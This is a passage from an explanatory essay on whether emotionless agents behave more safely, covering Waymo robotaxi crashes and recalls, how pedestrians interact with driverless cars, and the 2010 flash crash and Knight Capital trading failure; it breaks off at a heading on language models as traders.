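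Driving more cautiously would have delayed the robotaxi only slightly, since 100 metres takes about nine seconds longer at 10 mph than at 17 mph. If a false alarm means a nine-second delay and a miss means an injured child, then under the threshold rule the car should slow down even when the chance of a child running out is tiny. Sudden braking can do more harm than a short delay. In December 2025 a Waymo in Phoenix braked and changed lanes after a dog entered the road, and another vehicle ran into the back of it. Slowing early and gently makes that kind of crash less likely.

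Koopman has some evidence that caution matters more than reflexes in ordinary traffic. According to Axios' *Robot vs. human*, he notes that young drivers react faster than older ones but have much worse safety records. The comparison is only suggestive, because older drivers also have more experience, and age groups differ in when and how they drive.

A human driver who sees a school at drop-off time may feel mildly anxious and slow down as a result. Software could get the same result by estimating the chance that a child is hidden behind each parked or queueing vehicle and choosing a speed that allows for it. Waymo and Koopman disagree about whether the car allowed enough for this kind of risk.

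### The fleet's record

One crash cannot show whether a fleet is safe. Waymo publishes a running comparison with human drivers, which covers 271.3 million miles its cars had driven without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo counted seven crashes that injured pedestrians, 93% fewer than the roughly 93 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. There were also 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury and 95% fewer with a serious or fatal injury. The Santa Monica crash should be one of the seven pedestrian crashes, because the count includes minor injuries.

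Waymo counts its own cars' crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA, regardless of who was at fault. For human drivers, it uses police reports and mileage from the same counties. It leaves freeways out of the human figures and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since busy streets have more crashes. It also raises the number of human injury crashes, because an estimated 32% of them are never reported to the police.

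Without that last adjustment, the expected number of pedestrian crashes would fall from 93 to about 63, and Waymo's seven would still be almost 90% lower. Seven is a small enough number for chance to matter too, and a standard calculation puts the true reduction, with the adjustment, between about 84% and 97%.

Waymo has no data on how many miles people drive at each hour, so it can't adjust its comparison with human drivers for the time of day. The comparison also can't separate the software's skill from any difference in how pedestrians behave around a car with no driver.

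Outside researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group that insurers fund, have checked the general result with a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports of 736 crashes involving highly automated vehicles and discarded the 78% that they judged too minor for a reasonable person to report to the police. On that basis, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers from 2021 to 2024, and 91% fewer crashes in which they ran into the back of another vehicle.

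The institute's data, however, include only one pedestrian crash in about 50 million driverless miles, too few to support any conclusion about pedestrians. The estimated rate is 76% below the human rate, but the margin of error runs from 97% below to 69% above. The strong evidence on pedestrians comes from Waymo's own analysis of its later and much larger mileage. The company publishes the underlying data, so others can repeat the calculation.

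Teoh and colleagues also warn that having a lower crash rate than humans does not make a car "safe". The human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Comparing robotaxis with that average is the right way to decide whether a city is better off with them, but it is a weaker test of whether a particular car drove well past a particular school, because most people would expect more from a driver there than from the average motorist. Koopman wants regulators and companies to make the comparison crash by crash.

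### How much comes from never being tired

The claim that machines are safer because they do not tire sounds most plausible for driving. American police attribute only 1% or 2% of crashes to drowsiness in their reports, but they have no test for it and drivers seldom admit to it. In 2018 the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity, examined video of drivers' faces in the minutes before several hundred crashes. It found signs of drowsiness in about 9% of the crashes and nearly 11% of the more severe ones.

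Even if drowsiness caused every crash counted in the higher figure, drivers who never got tired would have only about a tenth fewer crashes, whereas Waymo has 82% fewer injury crashes. Most of Waymo's reduction must come from something else, such as sobriety, constant attention, faster reactions, or sensors that cover every direction at once.

Waymo has tried to measure the overall value of attention. It built a model of a human driver who is never impaired and never looks away from a developing danger, called NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict"). After running its own software through simulations of real fatal crashes, Waymo tested the model driver on the same crashes, according to techyes' *Waymo av safety study response time crash avoidance*. Waymo's software did better than the model driver, which also did very well.

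Waymo announced in 2022 that the model driver had avoided 62.5% of the crashes and cut the risk of serious injury by 84%. Waymo's software had avoided 75% and cut the risk by 93%. An alert, sober human would therefore have avoided about five-sixths as many of these crashes as the software. On this estimate, most of the benefit comes from constant attention, and a smaller part from being faster or seeing better than any person.

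The estimate has limits. Waymo designed both the software and the model it was compared with, and the software has changed a great deal since 2022. Fatal crashes probably involve more drunk, tired and distracted drivers than ordinary crashes do, which would make attention look more valuable than it usually is. The model removes fatigue, alcohol and distraction together, so it can't show the effect of fatigue alone. Waymo also can't use the model to calculate a crash rate for real traffic, because nobody knows how many miles people drive while rested, sober and attentive.

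Koopman's deeper objection is that the model starts when the danger becomes visible, so it can measure only how well a driver responds. A driver who approaches the queue at 17 mph and one who approaches at 10 mph may be equally attentive, but the model has no standard for judging their speeds. The 14 mph figure for Santa Monica has the same limitation, because it describes a person who had already chosen the same speed as the Waymo.

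Still, the evidence supports part of the argument for agents without human weaknesses. Fatigue causes crashes, and a robotaxi does not get tired. Feeling tired is a useful signal for human drivers to pull over, but a car whose attention never fades loses nothing by lacking it.

### School buses and closed freeways

American drivers must generally stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and stay stopped while children get on or off. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on too soon. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes this to an August update that changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The cars have a feature that keeps them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. After the update, the software began to classify a waiting Waymo as an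 obstacle to the bus, so the car moved off to get out of the way.

The cars had already detected the bus, so quicker reactions would not have helped. They put keeping out of the bus's way ahead of waiting for it, even while children might still have been crossing. The reason to wait had stopped influencing what they did, much as penalties soon stopped influencing the patients in the card game. The remedy was to reverse the two priorities.

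Waymo finished installing that change on 17 November 2025, and in December it formally recalled 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The school district in Austin, Texas, had recorded 19 violations. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in one of them, a car stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing the street.

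On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether Waymo's earlier software fix was adequate. The query is not a finding that the fix failed, but the agency found that most of the school bus incidents it had identified took place after Waymo had finished installing it. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

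At least one of the later violations had a different cause. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo in Austin that stopped for a bus on 12 January and asked a remote assistant in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus. Stopping to ask a human in uncertain cases is sensible, and the car did this correctly, but its safety then depended on how carefully the assistant looked at the picture.

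Five other vehicles passed the same bus that morning, four of them before the Waymo did. Human drivers evidently ignore stop arms too, whatever emotions they have. Waymo has said it is confident that its cars do better than human drivers around school buses. Koopman disputes this and thinks the available data suggest that they may be ten times worse. We can't settle this from one morning in Austin, or from the company's crash statistics, because these incidents ended without a collision.

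The same is true of a series of mistakes on freeways. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis after its cars drove into highway construction zones in at least 13 cases, ABC7 San Francisco reported in *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis after cars drive into closed highway work zones* (2026). Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three Waymo cars later entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, south of San Francisco, and another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Highway 280.

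California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, and the company then suspended its freeway rides in other states too. Waymo stresses that nobody crashed or got hurt at the Highway 101 site. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, both for entering closed freeway lanes and for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand.

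Most drivers feel uneasy when they see a line of patrol cars weaving across a freeway, even if they have never seen one before, and the unease gives them a reason to hang back until they understand what is happening. Waymo's recalls have each dealt with one kind of situation. Its engineers could instead make the car more cautious whenever a scene is unfamiliar, but on a freeway they would have to set the threshold carefully, because a car that stops in a fast lane over a false alarm may cause a crash.

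## Pedestrians facing cars with no driver

A driver's emotions also affect people outside the car. Someone waiting to cross a road can see a driver scowl, nod or stare at a phone, and use these social signals to guess whether the car will stop. A robotaxi has no driver to give such signals. Pedestrians also have good reason to think it will never be drunk, distracted or angry, and some researchers have argued that this could leave the car unable to get through a crowd.

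### Why a bad temper can be useful

The argument comes from nuclear strategy, where each side wants the other to believe a threat that would be ruinous to carry out. In *The Art of Commitment*, the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that being rational and cool-headed, or appearing so, does not always help, because an opponent will expect a calm person to reconsider before carrying out the threat. He uses an example from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, in which a chemist who makes explosives for anarchists walks safely past the London police with a bomb in his jacket and his hand on the trigger. The bomb protects him only because the police believe he would blow himself up along with them.

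Someone without the chemist's character can still make a threat believable by giving up the option to back down, which Schelling calls commitment. A general who burns the bridge behind his own troops cannot retreat, so the enemy has to decide whether there will be a fight.

In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), another economist, Robert Frank, proposed that emotions commit people in the same way from the inside. *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (Collins, 2012) gives two of his examples. Guilt stops people from cheating when they would gain by it, and anger drives them to punish a cheat even when doing so leaves them worse off. A person with these feelings can make promises and threats that a pure calculator cannot. A review in The New York Review of Books summarized Frank's conclusion as being that selfish calculators would do much worse than emotional people in the long run. But this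 works only if other people can see the feelings and the signs are hard to fake. If anyone could put on a convincing scowl, calculating people would do it too, and everyone would ignore scowls.

In *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*, Reed and DeScioli (2017) review their own experiments on whether emotional faces make people more believable. In one, the first player proposed how to split a dollar, and the second could accept the split or destroy the dollar. Before the offer, the second player sent a demand and a short video of her face. When she demanded 70 cents, first players offered her more if she looked angry than if she looked neutral. When she demanded 50 cents, people already found her threat believable, and the angry face made no difference.

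In another experiment, players had to decide whether a scout was telling the truth about the direction of an attack, knowing the scout had a 25% chance of being loyal. When the scout's face was neutral, 25% of players believed the warning, compared with 39% when it was frightened. A frightened face did not significantly help a merchant who denied carrying stolen gold, so fear seems to make warnings in particular more believable.

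These results support only the half of Frank's theory that says people treat a visible emotion as evidence of what someone will do. The faces belonged to an actress whom the researchers had trained, so players believed a display that was produced on purpose. In a separate experiment, people who smiled more were more likely to cooperate, whether their smiles were forced or genuine. *Emotions as strategic signals* also argues that the theory depends on the philosopher David Gauthier's idea that rational people would choose to become people who keep promises even when breaking them would be to their advantage, and that other writers have severely undermined that idea. Encounters on a street, though, depend only on the half of the theory that the experiments support.

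### The pedestrian's calculation

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and the one who swerves loses. If neither swerves, they crash, which is the worst outcome for both. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) describes crossing a road as a version of this game. On most streets pedestrians give way even where they have priority, because they have far more to lose from a collision and cannot be sure that the driver is sober and looking.

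Let *p* be the probability that the car fails to yield, *H* the harm if it hits the pedestrian, and *T* the value of the time saved by not waiting. Crossing is worthwhile when

*p* × *H* < *T*

Suppose a pedestrian values the time saved by not waiting at 1 and avoiding an injury at 5,000. If one car in 1,000 fails to yield, the expected harm from crossing is 5, so the pedestrian should wait. If one in 100,000 fails, the expected harm is 0.05, so the pedestrian should cross. The best choice changes at one in 5,000. The threshold rule applies again here, with waiting as the precaution, so pedestrians have more reason to step out in front of cars that yield more reliably.

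Millard-Ball concludes that pedestrians could cross in front of driverless cars with impunity wherever the cars have room to brake. He notes that a good way to win at chicken is to behave like a sociopath who would rather die than swerve, which a driverless car can't do. In UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*, he says the passenger's journey would be like "driving down a street filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children". He also sees a possible benefit, since slower cars could make city centres better places to walk, although cities might instead put up fences and crack down on jaywalking.

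Anger matters less to this argument than Frank's theory might suggest. Pedestrians wait for human drivers mainly because some are drunk or distracted, for example by a phone, though a driver's temper can also make them doubt that the car will stop. Pedestrians have no such doubt about a driverless car, which puts it at a disadvantage. A chauffeur known to be calm, sober and watchful would have the same trouble.

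### A car that always gives way

In *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, Camara and Fox (2022) describe a step-by-step version of the game that they developed with colleagues at the University of Leeds. A car and a pedestrian approach the same square of a grid, and each moves one or two squares per turn. Both lose a little for every turn they take, and a great deal if they collide. Working backwards from the possible endings gives the best choice at every distance. Two equally matched players should each give way with a probability that rises as they get closer, which leaves a small chance that neither does. A player with more to lose from a crash should give way more often.

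If the car always yields, the pedestrian's best choice is never to yield. A car that meets one such pedestrian after another makes no progress, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. In the model, the car solves this by occasionally refusing to yield. Some pedestrians will then wait, and the car can move. But the threat has to be real, so the car will occasionally hit someone.

Camara and Fox call this unethical and look for something milder that a car could do more often. They mention proposals to spray water at people who block the car on purpose, or to shame them with the horn, as human drivers do. In their own research, they explore having the car make pushy pedestrians uncomfortable by entering their personal space, which extends about 1.2 metres. Schelling describes a similar device for tanks facing rioters, a mildly electrified bumper, which is needed because nobody believes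 that the crew will crush people.

A milder threat must be carried out much more often to deter people. If a pedestrian minds a soaking ten times as much as the wait, waiting becomes the better choice only when the car soaks more than one in ten of the people who step out. Schelling also saw that a threat can't work on someone who does not hear it, does not understand it or has no self-control. The girl who ran out from behind an SUV in Santa Monica was not testing whether the car would yield.

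Whether cars would freeze in practice depends on how people weigh time against injury, which the Leeds group tried to measure. Pairs of volunteers who walked towards each other in a laboratory behaved as if a collision were about as bad as a three-second delay. They seem to have treated the task as a contest, and bumping into another person does little harm. In virtual reality, volunteers facing a simulated car accepted almost any delay to avoid a collision. People with those priorities might not cross even in front of a very reliable car. If an injury counts as 500,000 instead of 5,000, the expected harm at a failure rate of one in 100,000 is 5 again, so they should wait.

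### What people do at the kerb

Before California allowed driverless cars on its streets, researchers at Stanford disguised a driver as a car seat. Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Ghost Driver*, made the costume from wire mesh and papier-mâché under an ordinary seat cover. They fitted an electric Volkswagen with sensors for show and labelled it "Stanford Autonomous Car". *Ghost driver* (2015) reports that the disguise convinced more than 80% of participants in early field trials.

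The team expected trouble at the point where a pedestrian and a driver would normally look at each other. They observed 67 people who met the car at a crosswalk or a traffic circle on campus. On the second day, the hidden driver approached the crosswalk faster and braked later, and after stopping he briefly rolled forward just as the pedestrian was about to cross. People dealt with the car smoothly except when it moved into the crosswalk in front of them. *The Case for Implicit External Human-Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) describes a similar test in everyday traffic. The car surprised some pedestrians and others noticed nothing unusual, but all of them crossed in front of it.

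One reason may be that people seldom depend on the driver's face. Official American advice tells pedestrians to make eye contact with drivers. Large, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *On face value*, found that some studies treat eye contact as important, while others that observed real roads saw little of it. Pedestrians seem to judge mainly by a car's speed and distance. Marcus, Pitts and Motamedi (2025), in *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems*, describe how people judge by the car's movement first and may then look for a glance or a gesture to confirm their guess as the car gets close, which would fit both findings.

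Eye contact may also influence the driver more than the pedestrian. In an experiment that Rothenbücher and colleagues cite, drivers stopped more often for pedestrians who stared at them. A stare can't shame a robotaxi into stopping, but the car should stop anyway if it has detected the pedestrian.

The evidence is mixed on whether people cross more boldly in front of driverless cars. Marcus and colleagues cite one study in which people took more risks because they assumed the car would always yield, and another in which people were more careful. In their own online survey, only one of 153 people would have crossed immediately in front of an approaching driverless car, while 41% would have waited for it to stop. Large and colleagues mention field studies in which some pedestrians harassed the car or played with it to test its sensors, and another study in which some changed course to walk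 behind it. Most of these people had probably never met such a car before, and a single encounter cannot test the Leeds prediction, which is about people who have learned that the car always stops.

### Robotaxis that stopped being polite

San Francisco should be a better test because people there have lived with robotaxis for years. The clearest change in the city has been in how the cars drive.

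In December 2024 Geoffrey Fowler, a journalist at *The Washington Post*, described how Waymo's cars behaved when he used a marked crosswalk on his own street. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) reports that he recorded more than a dozen failing to stop in one week. He would step onto the crossing, look at the car and wait for it to stop, and it would drive past. Waymo told him that its software tries to predict whether a pedestrian will cross. Fowler objected that these predictions should not take precedence over a law meant to protect him.

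The prediction may explain what happened, because a person who pauses to watch a car looks like someone who intends to wait. Before going any further, Fowler wanted evidence that the car would stop, and the software may have needed evidence that he would keep going before it stopped the car. If a person had been driving, either of them could have nodded to show who should go first.

A dozen failures in a week do not give a failure rate without a count of the cars that did stop. And a car that drives past someone who has paused might still have braked if that person had kept walking. The formula uses the probability that the car will hit a person who steps out, but someone watching from the crossing sees only how often cars fail to yield, so he will probably overestimate the danger and wait. A car can therefore keep moving without the occasional collision that the Leeds model requires, as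 long as pedestrians can't tell whether it would have braked.

A year later, *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025, in *The Wall Street Journal*) reported that Waymo had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", in the words of Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at the company. The cars had a reputation for waiting at stop signs while everyone else went first. More recently, a driver had seen two of them change lanes together in a tunnel, and the police had pulled one over for an illegal U-turn.

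Ludwick said Waymo needed the change to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. A human driver stuck behind a stopped delivery truck would cross a double yellow line to get round it, and Waymo's cars now do the same. This fits the Leeds group's warning about cars that always give way, although Ludwick was talking about traffic in general and did not blame pedestrians for exploiting the cars. The cars became pushier because Waymo changed their software, not because they felt frustrated.

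One man told Bindley he was surprised when a Waymo began to accelerate just after he had walked past the front of it in a crosswalk. By Waymo's count, its cars still injure far fewer pedestrians than human drivers would, though a total covering several years would be slow to reflect a recent change.

### Whether motion is enough

When a car has no driver to look at, pedestrians can still watch how it moves. Tran, Dey and Tomitsch (2026), in *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed 620 publications on displays that tell people outside a driverless car what it is about to do. They describe slowing, stopping and edging forward as pedestrians' main source of information in today's traffic. They also note that early ghost-driver trials, in which a hidden driver made the car look driverless, found much the same.

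Motion is also hard to fake, as Frank's theory requires of emotional displays. A car can show a friendly light without slowing down, but slowing to 5 mph removes most of its power to hurt anyone. With the reaction time and braking assumed earlier for a driverless car, it could stop in 0.8 metres from that speed, compared with about 11 metres from 25 mph.

People have to guess why a driverless car is slowing. It may be yielding, approaching with caution or uncertain what to do, as Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026) point out in *eHMI for All*. They tested a possible remedy in virtual reality, a cyan band of light around the car that pulsed slowly when the car was going to yield. The 40 volunteers took turns as pedestrians, cyclists and drivers. In all three roles they felt safer with the light, trusted the cars more and found the situation less mentally demanding.

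Pedestrians can feel safer without being safer. When Marcus and colleagues added a display to the car in their survey, the number of people who said they would cross immediately rose from one to 13 out of 153. Everyone answered first about the plain car and then, after the display was explained, about the car that had it, so some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. Even if the effect is real, it is doubtful that crossing as soon as they see a car makes pedestrians safer.

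Tran and colleagues report that displays tend to do well in virtual reality but less consistently in physical trials, and that researchers still disagree about whether cars need them. In one physical trial, Large and colleagues filmed 520 pedestrians as they met a ghost-driver car on the road, and surveyed 64. People preferred a display with a human face and looked at it for longer, but many said they still relied on the car's movement. Waymo has tried a display in a rooftop dome, and Mercedes-Benz has approval for turquoise lamps that show when a car is driving itself. Most driverless cars in China seem to have no special display.

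A display can also mislead people about the rest of the road. In Colley and colleagues' simulated crossing, the driverless car stopped in the near lane, but the human-driven cars in the far lane did not. A pedestrian who took the car's display as permission to cross could have walked into their path. Partly for this reason, many researchers think a display should show only what the car is about to do and let the pedestrian decide whether to cross.

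Pedestrians can learn least from a car's motion once it has stopped, because a stationary car looks the same whether it will wait ten seconds or pull away at once. This may be why the Stanford car unsettled people when it rolled forward after stopping, and why the man in San Francisco did not expect the Waymo to accelerate behind him. A human driver who is about to set off often looks back at the road first, and a pedestrian may notice. A driverless car could give similar notice with a light that comes on a second or two before it moves. Pedestrians could learn to trust the light fairly quickly, because each time it came on they would see almost immediately whether the car moved.

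## Trading programs in the flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour, in what became known as the flash crash. Trading programs can judge what other traders will do only from prices, volumes and posted orders, and some of those figures were badly misleading that day. Most of the programs involved followed fixed rules, which makes them clear examples of affect-free agents, and their inability to panic did not prevent the crash.

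### The afternoon of 6 May

The official account is a joint report by the American regulators of share and futures trading, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited summary. Worries about Greek debt had unsettled markets all day. By 2:30 p.m. the Dow Jones index was down about 2.5%. Standing offers to buy E-Minis, futures contracts that track the S&P 500 share index, had fallen from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion.

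At 2:32 a mutual fund company, widely identified as Waddell & Reed, began to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. It used a program set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Within the previous year, the company had made a sale at least as large using manual trading and programs that took account of price and time. The first 75,000 contracts in that sale took more than five hours to sell, compared with 20 minutes this time.

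High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very quickly and rarely hold much for long, were among the first buyers. They built up about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44, while the price fell by about 3%. With few other buyers left, they began passing contracts to one another, which the regulators called a "hot-potato" effect. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The price dropped another 1.7%.

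The selling program responded to the rising volume by selling faster. High volume often means plenty of buyers, but it didn't that afternoon. Suppose two firms pass the same 1,000 contracts back and forth ten times in a minute. The volume is 10,000, so a program with a 9% target sells another 900, although neither firm holds more contracts than it did at the start.

A program that checked only the offers to buy E-Minis closest to the current price would have had little warning. In *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, a speech about the investigation that October, SEC adviser Gregg Berman (2010) said these offers held steady for most of the day. But the total, including offers further away, fell from about 100,000 contracts in the morning to 15,000 at 2:40 and about 1,000 some five minutes later.

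At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to climb. The selling program continued until about 2:51 and sold more than half of its contracts after the low point, while the price was rising quickly.

Many individual shares were still falling. The drop had triggered automatic pauses in the programs of firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell, and their staff had to decide whether to resume. Some firms offered worse prices or smaller quantities, and a significant number withdrew completely. In some shares, orders to sell at any price were then matched with "stub quotes", placeholder offers to buy for as little as a penny that firms post only because they must quote a price.

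Over 20,000 trades took place at prices that differed by at least 60% from those a few minutes earlier, and the exchanges later cancelled them. Most securities were back to normal prices by about 3:00. The Dow, which had been down nearly 1,000 points, closed 348 points lower.

### Whether the fast traders made it worse

Many people blamed high-frequency traders for the crash. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, tested this claim with confidential records that identified the account behind every E-Mini trade on 6 May and the three days before. From more than 15,000 accounts, they picked out those that bought and sold all day without building up large holdings, and classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders.

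Together, these 16 accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, so they were unlikely to absorb an order for 75,000. Kirilenko and colleagues also compared second-by-second changes in the accounts' holdings with changes in price, and found the same relationship during the crash as on the previous days. The high-frequency traders apparently did not cause the crash by suddenly trading differently.

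The trading programs' normal behaviour may still have made the crash worse. Their holdings tended to rise and fall with the price from second to second, whereas traditional dealers buy as prices fall. When the programs sold 2,000 contracts shortly before the halt, the price dropped significantly further. A human trader who sold like this might be accused of panic, but the programs were keeping their holdings small, as they did every day. The slower dealers in the study did change their pattern of trading, yet they kept the contracts they had bought until after the halt. The programs acted consistently under pressure, which people often count as an advantage of machines, but this did not steady the market.

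The share market was similar, with Berman reporting that 17 high-frequency firms went from neutral to net selling in the 15 minutes before 2:45, roughly in line with everyone else. They "did ride that wave down", in his words, but do not seem to have started it.

The role of the large order is less certain. Its individual sales did not coincide with all the falls in price, and Berman thinks it caused damage by changing how other traders behaved. In 2015 American authorities also accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel, a practice called spoofing. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing the next year. How much he contributed is disputed, but spoofing works only if other traders or their programs treat posted orders as evidence of what people want to buy and sell.

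### Too little caution, and too much at once

The selling program was reckless because the only market condition it responded to was trading volume. A person selling by hand would probably have slowed down as the price fell 3% in four minutes. A minimum price or a limit on speed would have made the program slow down too, and the company had used programs with such controls before.

The firms that withdrew had the opposite problem. Pausing was sensible for any one of them, because a needless pause loses a few minutes' profit, while trading on faulty data or through a real disaster could lose far more. The exchanges might also cancel one half of a deal and leave the firm stuck with the other. Under the threshold rule, each firm should pause on fairly weak evidence of danger.

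That calculation leaves out the harm a firm does to others when it leaves the market. The harm is small if other firms stay, but the alarms were not independent. Suppose 20 firms each pause in one market shock out of ten. If their reasons are unrelated, the chance that all 20 pause in the same shock is one in 10²⁰. If they all watch the same price and have the same threshold, the chance is one in ten. In a real market the thresholds differ, but each withdrawal can push the price down far enough to trigger the next.

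Berman gives the example of Procter & Gamble, whose shares were at one point down 23% on the day. Nobody in the market put up the roughly $25 million needed to stop the fall, and a minute later the shares were down 36%. They then rose more than 25% in five minutes, so anyone bold enough to buy would have made a large profit.

The crash is an imperfect test of agents without emotion because people also took part in the withdrawal. Programs paused automatically, but staff decided whether to switch them back on. Some told investigators they had feared a cataclysmic event they had not yet heard about. Berman had expected to hear about technical faults and found it hard to convey the emotion in the interviews. Still, the staff had good reason to stay out, since they could not tell whether the prices on their screens were real.

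### Forty-five minutes without a stop

On 1 August 2012, in a calmer market, a program at the American broker Knight Capital malfunctioned. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), it made more than four million trades in about 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second, while handling 212 small customer orders. Knight bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, sold short another $3.15 billion, and lost more than $460 million.

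The fault was in an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and counted the shares traded so it would stop when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not retest the function. In 2012 a technician installing new software missed one of eight servers. The new software reused the signal that had once switched on Power Peg. On the eighth server, that signal still switched on the old function, which kept sending orders because the counter no longer stopped it.

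Power Peg kept sending new orders because it no longer received the signal to stop. Another part of Knight's system detected that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached Power Peg.

Knight had many other warnings. Before the market opened, its computers sent staff 97 automatic e-mails that mentioned "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them. When the market opened, senior staff saw large holdings build up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop trading. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop at $2 million would have halted trading almost at once. That limit might be too low for an account that held several kinds of trade, but even an automatic stop at $100 million would have halted the program in under a minute.

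People with ordinary human emotions watched throughout and did not stop it either. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its staff looked for the problem while the program was still trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which switched on Power Peg there too. Any alarm they felt did not help, because they needed an instruction to disconnect first and investigate afterwards.

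Knight had also missed an earlier chance to improve its controls. In October 2011 it lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its desks mistakenly used test data in live trading, but it fixed only that problem. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC (2013) case, the first under a rule requiring brokers to control such risks.

### Human traders under stress

Human traders have had worse crashes. On 19 October 1987 the Dow fell 22.6%, still its largest one-day percentage fall. The economist Robert Shiller sent questionnaires to investors that week, and about two in five of the professionals who replied had noticed symptoms of anxiety such as sweaty palms, a rapid pulse or trouble concentrating. Many people complained that dealers had stopped answering their telephones, which would have removed buyers much as the automatic pauses did in 2010.

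Rules also contributed to the 1987 crash. To limit their own losses, many large funds used "portfolio insurance", a strategy of selling futures as prices fell, with computers working out how much to sell. Together, these sales added to the fall. Both crashes involved frightened people and machines, so neither shows how one would behave without the other. The clearest difference is speed. The Dow took about two years to regain its 1987 peak, while most of the damage in 2010 was over in 20 minutes. But the circumstances also differed, because the flash crash began with one large order, while many investors in 1987 already thought shares were too expensive.

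Studies of individual traders give more direct evidence about emotion. In a study published in 2002, Andrew Lo and Dmitry Repin attached sensors to ten professional traders while they worked. The traders' skin conductance rose at sudden market events, and measures such as heart rate changed when prices became volatile. Less experienced traders tended to react more strongly, but experienced ones reacted too. Bodily arousal is evidently a normal part of skilled trading, although the study could not establish whether it helped.

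In 2005 Lo and Repin, with the psychologist Brett Steenbarger, reported on 80 day traders who filled in daily surveys of their emotions during a five-week training course. Those who reacted more intensely to both gains and losses made worse trades. This fits the coin game, in which patients with blunted emotions earned more than healthy players. But it is only a correlation, and some traders may have been more emotional because they were doing badly. All the traders had some emotions, so the result is evidence in favour of milder reactions but little evidence about having none.

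### Stopping everyone at once

Unlike the firms' own pauses, the five-second halt came from the Chicago exchange's safeguard against chains of stop orders, which are instructions to sell automatically once the price falls to a set level. Each sale can push the price down far enough to set off the next. The exchange stopped trading if such a chain would have moved the E-Mini by more than six index points, or about 0.6% at the time. During the halt, traders could still place, change or cancel orders, and an auction then set a new starting price.

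A firm that pauses alone withdraws its offers while others keep selling. When an exchange pauses everyone, nobody can sell into the gap, and buyers have time to return. Berman compares the problem to a stadium, where everyone can see if the whole crowd stands or the whole crowd sits, but not if half of them stand. The halt lasted five seconds, which is hardly enough time for a person to think but a long time for a program. According to MarketWatch's summary, buying interest increased during the halt and selling pressure eased. The timing suggests that the halt caused the recovery, but one case cannot prove it.

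Exchanges call such rules circuit breakers. The United States had adopted them for the whole share market after 1987, but the fall on 6 May was not deep enough to trigger them. From June 2010 the SEC let exchanges pause trading in a single large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved 10% within five minutes. A later system prevents trades outside a moving price band and pauses trading in a share only if its price stays at the edge of the band. The market-wide breakers now stop trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7%, which happened on four days in March 2020.

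In effect, a circuit breaker applies the threshold rule to the whole market, and it too can be set badly. In January 2016 China introduced one that paused trading when the market fell 5% and closed it for the day when the fall reached 7%. It closed the market twice in four days before regulators suspended it. A common explanation is that as the limit approached, investors rushed to sell before they were locked out. Limits on single shares can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015 American exchanges halted individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times, which made it hard for traders to work out what many funds were worth.

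### Language models as traders

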